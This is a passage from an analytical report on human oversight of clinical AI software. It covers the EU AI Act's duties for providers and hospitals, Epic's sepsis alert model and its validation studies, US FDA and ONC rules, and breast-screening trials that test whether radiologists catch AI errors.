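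Even complete figures are easy to misread. Suppose the instructions give a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that the software flags 90% of tumours, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it leaves 90% of tumour-free images unflagged. On bedside images, sensitivity falls to 70%. The table shows the results for 1,000 bedside images and 1,000 other images if 20 in each group show a tumour.

| | Standard machine | Bedside machine |
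|---|---|---|
| Tumours flagged | 18 | 14 |
| Tumours missed | 2 | 6 |
| False flags | 98 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 18/116 ≈ 16% | 14/112 ≈ 13% |

A physician told only that the software is "90% accurate" may expect nine out of ten flags to be correct, when more than four out of five are false. She may also not know that it misses three times as many tumours on bedside images. Article 13 only requires the company to give this information to the deployer, so the document forgotten in the purchasing department could satisfy it.

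### Five abilities for the overseer

The company must design the software so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can do this by building safeguards into the software, identifying measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. The European Commission's *Article 14* (2026) also requires the company to supply the software in a form that lets the overseers do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

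| Ability under Article 14(4) | On a working day |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | The physician knows about the weakness on bedside images. A senior radiologist notices that the number of flags has doubled since Monday's update. |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | The screen reminds the physician that an image without a flag may still show a tumour, and her training includes images the software got wrong. |
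| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She knows that most flags are false, and that the coloured overlay marks a place on the image without showing what is there. |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She reports a scar where the software flagged a tumour. She reads another image without the software because the patient has had part of a lung removed. |
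| (e) Interrupt the system so that it stops safely | Someone on duty can switch the software off during a fault, and the physicians can go on reading images without it. |

Physicians override the software for individual patients as part of their ordinary work, but switching it off for the whole hospital is a bigger decision, and the hospital has to decide who may make it at night. Stopping the software safely also takes some planning. If the hospital uses it to sort waiting images by urgency, switching it off could leave some patients at the bottom of a list that nobody is updating. The system would need to restore the order in which the images arrived.

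The list matches two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight fairly well. Abilities (a) and (c) concern what the overseer knows, and (d) and (e) concern what she can change. Ability (b) concerns her attention, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that awareness of a bias is weak protection against it. Article 14 does not mention fatigue, workload or a bonus for fast reading, any of which could make the other abilities useless.

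The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance, than about diagnosis. It has no rule that two people must confirm a diagnosis, but at least two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match before a deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

### What the hospital must do

Article 26 sets out the hospital's own duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarizes them as following the instructions, arranging competent oversight, monitoring the system, managing input data, keeping logs and reporting problems.

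Before it starts using the software, the hospital must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. For the physician, competence means she can read a chest X-ray without help from the software. Training should cover this particular product, including its known weaknesses. Authority means she can reject a flag without asking a manager. Article 26 does not define "support", but a physician with a few seconds per image hardly has it. The hospital must also tell affected staff and their representatives about the software in advance.

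The hospital is otherwise free to organize oversight. It could assign it to the physician who signs the reports, assign it to a senior radiologist, or divide it between them. This flexibility is useful because a small clinic and a university hospital have very different staff. However, the Act does not expressly require a hospital to record who is responsible for what.

Once the software is running, the hospital is responsible for the images it feeds in, as far as it controls them. If it replaces its X-ray machines and the new images have a different contrast, it must check whether they still suit the software. It must also monitor how the software performs. The senior radiologist might find, for example, that the software has flagged far fewer tumours since an update. If the hospital has reason to think that the software may endanger patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must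 suspend its use, even without proof or an injured patient, and inform the company or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

If a serious incident occurs, the hospital must immediately inform the company first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include any incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to someone's health. A tumour that both the software and the physician missed might qualify, although it could be hard to show that the software contributed to the harm. For medical devices, Article 73 limits the company's incident reports under the Act to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has a separate reporting system for deaths and injuries. Article 26 does not state this limit for hospitals.

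The hospital must keep the logs that the software generates automatically, if it controls them, for a period that suits the software's purpose and lasts at least six months. If the software runs on the company's servers, the company may have to keep them instead. Six months is short for software that looks for cancer, because a patient whose tumour it missed in January may not be diagnosed until the following year. By then, a hospital that had kept the logs for only six months could no longer check what the software had displayed. Since the period must suit the software's purpose, the hospital has good reason to keep these logs for longer.

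Under Article 26(11), deployers must tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, but only if Annex III lists the system's use. The same limit applies to Article 27, which requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. Annex III includes software that ranks emergency patients by urgency but not software that reads X-rays. A hospital would therefore have to tell an emergency patient about its triage software, but these provisions would not require it to tell her about the software that read her X-ray. Data protection law or national rules on patients' rights may still require it to do so.

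### Whether overseers succeed

The company and the hospital could do all of this without finding out whether the physician catches the software's mistakes. Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee "effectively", but it does not define the word or set a test for it. The Act is stricter about the software itself. The company must test the software against measures and thresholds chosen in advance and declare its accuracy in the instructions.

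The rules on logs have a similar gap. Logs for remote biometric identification must record who verified each result, but the Act does not expressly require logs for X-ray software to show whether the physician accepted or rejected a flag. A hospital may therefore have no record from which to judge her oversight.

Article 9 arguably fills some of this gap. The company must judge that the risk remaining after all its safeguards is acceptable. If it relies on physicians to find the tumours its software misses, that judgement depends on how often they find them, and a notified body could ask for evidence. The company may also test the software under real conditions, with physicians using it. But Article 9 does not explicitly require the company to check whether a trained physician will notice what the software misses, so it could just assume so.

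Leaving a fixed pass mark out of the Act also makes sense. Article 14 covers credit scoring and border control as well as medicine, and the most obvious measure, how often people override the system, can mislead. In the example of 1,000 images from a standard machine, the software produced 98 false flags and 18 correct ones. Suppose one physician rejects all 98 false flags, and another also rejects 98 flags, 10 of which mark real tumours. Both override 84% of the flags, but the second physician sends 10 more patients home with an undetected tumour.

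To tell these physicians apart, the hospital needs to know how many of the software's errors each one corrects and how many of its correct results each one overturns. It could compare their reports with later diagnoses or mix in images with known diagnoses. Researchers use similar methods to test whether professionals catch AI errors. Both methods take time and money, and later diagnoses arrive slowly.

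The objection to Article 14 is therefore correct about the text, but a single threshold for all overseers would be a poor remedy. A duty to measure and record overseers' performance with the system would be more useful. Technical standards could set out how to do this for each type of system, but the standards for high-risk AI are delayed.

### What applies now

The EU changed the Act's timetable partly because the standards were late. The preamble to the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also cites delays in setting up national authorities and systems for conformity assessment. The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start only after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member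 states' governments, rejected this mechanism and chose fixed dates. Parliament approved the changes in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The changes took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Rules | Start date | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices and AI literacy | 2 February 2025, with later amendments | Training for staff who use the X-ray software |
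| Duty to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | A chatbot that answers patients' questions |
| High-risk rules for the stand-alone uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Software that ranks emergency patients |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | The chest X-ray software |

Articles 13, 14 and 26 therefore do not yet bind the company or the hospital in the X-ray case. The MDR, data protection law and the physician's professional duties already apply, and so does Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The amended version requires them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but not to guarantee a particular level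 for any individual. According to the preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organization and burdened smaller companies in particular.

A hospital must still offer training suited to its staff and to the people on whom it uses AI. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, expects organizations to document their training and awareness programmes but not to certify each person's competence. This is a low standard for a physician who uses software to look for cancer. Article 26 will go further by requiring the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training, but a hospital could meet just the weaker duty until August 2028.

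For some software, the wait could be much longer. Under Article 111(2), the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to a system already on the market or in service before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. If the hospital buys the X-ray software in 2027 and the company never redesigns it, Articles 13, 14 and 26 might never apply to it. The exception is systems intended for use by public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. A public hospital may fall under this exception while a private hospital with the same software does not. Software companies often update their products, and a major update after August 2028 could bring an older system under the rules.

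### The proposal to take medical devices out

In December 2025 the Commission proposed reforming the MDR and its counterpart for laboratory tests, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), mainly to make device approval faster and cheaper. The proposal, COM(2025) 1023, would also move both regulations from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B.

Companies must follow both the AI Act's high-risk rules and the product law for products in Section A. Only a few provisions of the Act apply to products in Section B, such as cars and trains, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. Under Section B, the X-ray software would still be a high-risk system, but the Act itself would impose almost no duties on the company or the hospital. The Commission could instead add requirements for AI to the device rules, and would have to "take into account" the Act's requirements for high-risk systems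 when doing so.

The German Medical Association (2026) objects that the MDR has no concept of a deployer. If Article 26 no longer applied to medical devices, no rule in the MDR would oblige the hospital to assign an overseer, monitor the software or control the images it feeds in. The association argues that physicians are responsible for the whole process of diagnosis and treatment and must be able to oversee the software's part in it. It wants the EU either to drop this part of the proposal or to write the high-risk requirements and Article 26 into the MDR. Its fallback amendment would require the Commission to "include" the Act's requirements, whereas the proposal requires it only to take them into account.

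The structure of the AI Act supports this objection. The proposal refers to Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. That section contains the design rules in Articles 13 and 14, but the hospital's duties are in Section 3. The Commission could copy every requirement in Section 2 into the device rules and still not oblige a hospital to appoint anyone. National law may fill part of the gap. A German ordinance, for example, allows only people with suitable training or experience to use medical devices. But such rules differ between countries, and requiring users to be qualified does not settle who monitors an AI system or who may stop it.

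MedTech Europe, the medical technology industry's trade association, supports moving medical devices to Section B. Olbrechts (2026) made its case in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, three months before the German physicians published their paper. Olbrechts gives the example of a company that develops software for detecting cancer in tissue samples. Under the IVDR or MDR, the company already has to show that its product is clinically valid and monitor its safety after the sale. Olbrechts argues that a separate assessment of the AI component would repeat this work without adding a meaningful check for patients. Human oversight, transparency and data governance would remain mandatory, but the notified bodies would assess them together with the rest of the device.

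This is a reasonable argument about the company's duties, although the AI Act already lets companies combine their documents and tests under the two sets of rules. It is less convincing about the hospital's duties, because naming an overseer does not duplicate anything in the company's conformity assessment. Olbrechts also wants the device rules to reflect Section 3 of the Act's high-risk chapter, which includes Article 26. But he would put the AI requirements in Annex I of the MDR, which sets safety and performance requirements for devices and is an odd place for a hospital's staffing duties. The EU could give the industry its single assessment and leave Article 26 in force for hospitals.

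The July amendments already provide a way to do something like this. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws in Section A offer equal or better protection, and it may then limit the matching duties in the AI Act. It can do so for Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not for Article 26. The company could therefore avoid some duplicate work, while the hospital would keep all its duties.

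Both sides accept that patients could face a period in which neither set of rules clearly applies. Olbrechts also accepts that some notified bodies lack the expertise to assess AI, and he asks the Commission to write specific requirements quickly. The German Medical Association wants medical devices to stay under the AI Act until the new rules are in force.

### Where Parliament and the Council stand

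The question first came up in the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, where Parliament wanted to handle the AI requirements for medical devices entirely within device law and the Council wanted to keep both sets of rules. The Council prevailed in the agreement of 7 May 2026, an outcome MedTech Europe regrets in *AI Act deal lands* (2026). The agreement did remove machinery from the Act's direct high-risk rules. MedTech Europe said it would pursue the question of medical devices in the reform of the device regulations.

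Agence Europe's *EU member states support simplification of rules but are awaiting adjustments* reports that several national delegations supported a single framework for medical devices that include AI. In Parliament, the public health committee has approved a version of the reform that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 8 December 2026 the Council agreed on its own position, a compromise drafted by the Irish presidency, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026).

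The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing and certification companies, has criticized both versions. It warned that the committee's text would exempt devices from the AI Act, and its *Medizinprodukte* says that the Council's position would lower the safety requirements for AI. The association's members earn money from independent testing, so they have an interest in keeping the requirements strict. Still, the criticism suggests that the Council has moved some way from its position in May.

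Medical devices remain in Section A and the August 2028 date stands unless Parliament and the Council agree on a common text that changes this. A hospital that buys X-ray software in the meantime cannot be sure that Article 26 will ever apply to it, but it can still name someone to oversee the software and use the contract to secure the information described in Article 13.

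## Sepsis alerts and what hospitals are told about them

The physician in the X-ray case sees the software's output when she opens an image. Other clinical decision support software runs continuously on patients' records and alerts staff when it calculates a high risk. Hundreds of US hospitals use such software to predict sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in hospital have sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances, but sepsis is often hard to distinguish from other conditions in the first hours.

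### How the alerts reach staff

Epic Systems released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. More than half of US hospitals and health systems were using the company's record software in 2021. The model uses the patient's electronic record, including any antibiotic orders, to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, with a higher score meaning a higher risk of sepsis.

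When the score reaches a threshold, the record system alerts staff. The hospital chooses the threshold and decides who receives the alerts. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a committee chose a threshold of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues explain in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). After an alert, a nurse or physician still has to examine the patient and decide whether to order blood tests or antibiotics. Nurses can dismiss alerts they think are wrong but cannot change the threshold.

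### The Michigan test of 2021

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had not used this hospital's data to develop the model, so the test was an *external validation*. They used the hospital's threshold of 6. The following table uses their published counts and treats each hospitalization as one patient.

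| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all patients but only 33% of those with sepsis (843 of 2,552). The researchers found an area under the curve of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

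The alerts also created work for staff, who would have to examine 6,971/843 ≈ 8 flagged patients to find one with sepsis. But many of the 843 were already receiving timely antibiotics, and an alert adds little when the physician has already acted. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have to examine about 38 flagged patients to find one of them. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports the researchers' calculation that staff would have to make 109 evaluations to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours, if they responded every time a score passed the threshold. The last column below assumes that each examination takes ten minutes.

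| What staff examine | What they hope to find | Examinations per case | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each flagged patient once | Any sepsis during the stay | 8 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Each flagged patient once | Sepsis without timely antibiotics | 38 | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| The patient at every alert | Sepsis within four hours | 109 | 18 hours 10 minutes |

### What a heavy alert load does to oversight

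Over the 319 days of the study, the model flagged about 22 patients a day, 19 of whom did not have sepsis. A nurse who dismissed every alert without looking would have been right 88% of the time. After weeks of false alarms, many people start dismissing most alerts without looking, which researchers call alert fatigue.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the nurse still has the power to act on an alert, but her workload weakens her self-control and perhaps her willingness to look. Even with a written procedure, a named recipient and a log of every alert, the hospital's oversight could be nominal because nobody has time to judge each alert.

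The alerts also take time away from patients the software has not flagged. In Michigan, about five of these patients a day had sepsis. Staff who trust the software may be reassured when there is no alert, which is a form of automation bias. Staff on the same ward can therefore ignore correct alerts because of alert fatigue and also rely on the software to find the patients it misses.

### Epic's response

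Epic disputed the findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's argument that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals should do first. In Epic's view, the researchers' low threshold would suit a rapid response team, which goes to deteriorating patients across the hospital and wants to check many of them. A higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms for ward nurses and physicians.

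A higher threshold would reduce the number of alerts, but it could not have found any of the 1,709 patients the model missed at a threshold of 6, and it would probably have missed more. A threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range.

Epic's better argument is that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. Sepsis can kill within days, so 38 short examinations may be worthwhile to find one untreated patient, but only if staff examine the 38th patient as carefully as the first. The company also cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. That study compared patients before and after the hospital turned the alerts on, so other changes in care could explain some or all of the reduction.

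The dispute was partly about how to define sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who co-led the Michigan study, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. A model based on that definition predicts when clinicians will recognize sepsis, so it is of limited help in finding cases they have missed.

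### What later studies found

Kamran and colleagues tested this directly with 77,582 hospitalizations at the same hospital. They calculated the first version's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
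| Only scores before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids and certain blood tests. Before any of these were ordered, the model performed slightly worse than chance. Its high accuracy in the first row came largely from scores calculated after physicians had begun to suspect sepsis, partly because the model treated their antibiotic orders as evidence of it. The last row is a hard test because a model has less information early in a stay, but a warning would also be most useful then.

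The first version's results also varied between hospitals, and were worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They set the threshold in each system so that the model would flag 60% of sepsis cases. The new version was better in all four systems, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. It remained fairly accurate (0.80 to 0.90) when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed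 signs of suspecting sepsis, which answers the most serious criticism of the old model.

With the improvement, staff would have to examine between 4 and 8 flagged patients to find one with sepsis, down from between 7 and 14. But a hospital that wants to catch sepsis in the next 12 hours would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate. The study was not designed to show whether the alerts save lives.

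Epic told the researchers that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the first.

### When US law treats such software as a medical device

Since 2016, the US 21st Century Cures Act has excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's device rules. To be excluded, software must meet all four criteria below. The examples come from, or closely follow, the FDA's 2026 guidance on how it interprets the law, *Clinical Decision Support Software*.

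| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment | Software that uses a radiologist's written report | The chest X-ray software |
| 2. Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Software that uses a single blood glucose result | Software that uses a stream of readings from a glucose monitor |
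| 3. Supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | A ranked list of treatments for a physician to consider | An insulin calculator for patients |
| 4. Enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on it | Treatment options for kidney failure that cite the guidelines and show how the patient matches them | A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram without disclosing which information influenced it |

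The FDA recommends that developers seeking to meet the fourth criterion state the software's purpose, the patients it is for and the information it needs. They should describe in plain language how it works, the data behind it and the results of validation. The software should flag missing or unexpected data for each patient. The mammogram tool does not meet the criterion, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reports its overall performance, because a physician cannot tell whether those cases resemble her own patients.

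Software can also fail the fourth criterion if its users have too little time. The FDA does not think a professional can independently review a recommendation during an urgent task, and it warns that urgency makes automation bias worse. Its list of device functions therefore includes software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. Epic's alerts appear to fit this description, but the guidance is not binding and lists no specific products. A hospital also cannot tell from the classification alone whether the FDA has reviewed the software it uses.

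### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance, and on 29 January it reissued the new version with a minor correction. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes the main changes and notes that the agency did not ask for public comment first.

The 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options, or a risk score for a specific disease. Under the new guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The new guidance's examples include some risk scores, such as a tool that estimates the risk of future heart trouble from blood pressure, weight, smoking and a blood test. That tool can now avoid FDA review, but it remains under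 FDA oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The agency does not explain how far in the future the predicted event must be for a tool to avoid review.

Under the new guidance, developers may also describe how their software works in more general terms, and they should put the information most relevant to the decision first. A short summary is more useful than a long technical document to a physician between patients, and it lets companies protect trade secrets. But it may also leave out details that would reveal a weakness, such as Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis.

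Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. That is right for sepsis alerts, which were devices under the old guidance and still are. The change is larger for slower risk scores. Gonzalez and Newberger question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores without proper validation can harm patients.

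Under either version, the fourth criterion depends on what the developer intends professionals to be able to do. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review a recommendation, but it does not require evidence that physicians on a busy ward actually do so. (Experiments on explanations, in the next section, suggest that many do not.)

### The rule on facts about predictive tools

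Another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), approached the problem through its certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified systems to take part in some Medicare programmes. Certified systems support care in more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

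From January 2025, the HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) required companies that supplied predictive tools as part of a certified system to show users 31 "source attributes" for each tool. These covered who developed and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Companies also had to manage the tool's risks. People often compared the list to a food label and called it a "model card". It was similar in purpose to Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, but it did not set a minimum accuracy.

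In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and the whole model card. ONC "significantly scaled back its approach" in the final rule of October 2026, according to Landi (2026) in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, and removed only 14 criteria. But the final rule still removes the model card, eliminating both the source attributes and the duty to manage risks. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

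### Arguments for and against the model card

According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation*, ONC proposed removing the model card because nobody had demonstrated that it was useful in clinical care and because removing it matched the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ONC also argues that fewer requirements overall will give developers more time for what hospitals need and make it easier for new companies to compete. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the whole rule will save an estimated $1.55 billion. The model card accounts for only part of this. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the developers of record systems, broadly welcomed the final rule without mentioning AI.

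The government originally justified the model card by arguing that clinicians needed a consistent set of basic facts to judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* notes that the requirements were narrow but among the only federal transparency rules for AI in healthcare. Without them, each hospital will have to ask for the information in its contract. A large university hospital can probably insist on it, but a small rural one may have to accept whatever the company offers.

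ONC's point about usefulness has some merit, since a nurse with an urgent alert will not read 31 facts about a model. But the requirement had been in effect for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove it, which left little time to collect evidence. It was also reasonable to expect most of the benefit earlier, when a hospital decides whether to buy a tool and how to set it up. The information could help then even if it does not help clinicians at the bedside.

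The history of Epic's model supports both sides of the debate over disclosure. Epic had an information sheet for the model long before the rule, but the sheet's accuracy figures were much higher than those the Michigan researchers found. A hospital that relied on the sheet would have expected too much of the model. But a hospital that also knew how Epic had defined sepsis and its onset could have seen why the figures might not hold on its own wards. Disclosure mainly helped readers who knew what to ask, and a standard list could have helped the others.

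### What a hospital has to find out for itself

At the bedside, a few facts about the patient are more useful than a full account of the model. For example, Epic's second version cannot make accurate predictions in the first hour if the patient has no result yet from a complete blood count, a common laboratory test. If the screen showed that the result was missing, a nurse would know not to be reassured by the lack of an alert. It would also help the nurse to know what share of alerts on the ward are correct, such as one in five. The developer can provide the message about the missing result, but calculating the share of correct alerts requires the hospital's own data.

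The results from the four health systems show how much a developer's figures leave open.

| Question | What the developer can disclose | What the hospital has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Which threshold should it use? | A recommended range | The score that flags 60% of its sepsis cases, which was 14 in one system and 37 in another |
| How many patients develop sepsis before the model works properly? | That it needs a blood count in the first hour | The share of its sepsis patients who meet the definition in that hour without one, which ranged from 10% to 30% |
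| Do alerts come before staff notice? | How it defined the onset of sepsis | The typical lead over its own clinicians, which ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours |

A hospital that copied one system's threshold of 37 could miss many patients whom a threshold of 14 would find. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients, but note that hospitals often adopt sepsis tools without doing so.

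The best time for such a test is before the alerts go live. The hospital can run the model silently, without showing staff the scores, and later compare them with what happened to the patients. It should count only the scores that came before staff acted, try several thresholds, and work out how many alerts a day each one would send to a particular nurse or team. It can then choose a threshold that the staff can cope with, send the alerts to a different team or decide not to use the model. (Who should run the test is a matter for the later section on roles.)

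Once the alerts are live, the test becomes harder to interpret. Staff may order more cultures and antibiotics because of an alert, and researchers often use these same orders to identify sepsis, so the model can appear more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study, which began after the new version was in use. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates, which suggests the effect was small. A hospital also needs to repeat its test when Epic updates the model or when its patient population changes.

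Local testing has limits, especially in small hospitals. Suppose a hospital has 80 sepsis cases a year and the model flags 48 of them, or 60%. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 49% to 71%. It would take years to find out whether the model works equally well for men and women or for older and younger patients. Such a hospital could pool its results with those of similar hospitals. On its own, it can count its alerts within a week and see whether staff have time to answer them.

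## Breast screening and experiments on whether professionals catch AI errors

Human oversight protects patients from an AI model's errors only if staff notice them. A hospital that tests a sepsis model on its own patients learns how often the model is wrong, but not how often staff catch the errors. Much of the best evidence on this comes from breast screening, where radiologists read many similar images and later diagnoses show which cancers they missed.

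### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have one every year or two, and radiologists find cancer in about five or six of every thousand women screened. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's images, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. In Germany the two work independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may settle difficult cases, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains. The programme then recalls women with suspicious images for further tests.

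In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which covers more than 250,000 Danish mammograms, the first radiologist alone found 63.7% of cancers, while double reading by two radiologists, with arbitration, found 73.9%. Both approaches correctly cleared about 98% of healthy women.

If the second radiologist were as good as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 0.363 × 0.363 ≈ 13% of cancers, and together they would find 87%. The actual figure was lower, probably because some tumours are hard for anyone to see and because an arbitrator sometimes dismisses a correct suspicion. The same limit applies when one reader is a machine, and a second reader of either kind is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first.

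Double reading also takes a lot of work. Radiologists look at hundreds of images a week, most of them normal, and many countries have too few radiologists.

### How the Swedish trial used AI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could save radiologists some of the work of double reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the examinations with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The software also supported radiologists in detecting suspicious findings.

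The review *Augmentation or erosion?* says that an interim analysis covered the first 80,033 women. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations in the AI group went to a single radiologist and that the reading workload fell by 44.3%. These two figures are consistent, because if one radiologist reads 90 of every 100 examinations and two read each of the other 10, the total is 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%.

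Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The following table applies these rates to 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer.

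| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 48 | 44 |
| Cancers missed | 12 | 16 |
| False alarms | 149 | 149 |
| Readings by radiologists | about 11,000 | 20,000 |

The trial's main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This 12% difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly lie between 35% fewer interval cancers and 18% more. The result ruled out an increase of more than 20%, which was the trial's goal.

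The table simplifies the trial by giving both groups the same number of cancers. In the trial, radiologists in the AI group found about 75 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, and a few might never have harmed the women. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers a real benefit more likely than overdiagnosis, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

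If the software gives a woman with cancer a low score, it fails to warn the radiologist and also removes the second reader who might have seen the tumour. The interval cancer figures suggest that this did not happen often enough to cancel out the gains.

### Why the trial does not measure error-catching

MASAI measured how many cancers the software and the radiologists found together. Very different kinds of oversight could produce the same total, as two imaginary clinics show. Each screens 60 women with cancer.

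| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software marks | 48 | 40 |
| Of these, cancers the radiologist accepts | 48 | 38 |
| Cancers the software misses | 12 | 20 |
| Of these, cancers the radiologist finds | 0 | 10 |
| Total found | 48 | 48 |

Suppose two clinics that use AI software for breast screening each find 80% of cancers. The radiologist in clinic A always agrees with the software and catches none of the cancers it misses, while the radiologist in clinic B catches half of those missed by the software there. If an update made the software worse, the radiologist in clinic A would catch none of the additional missed cancers.

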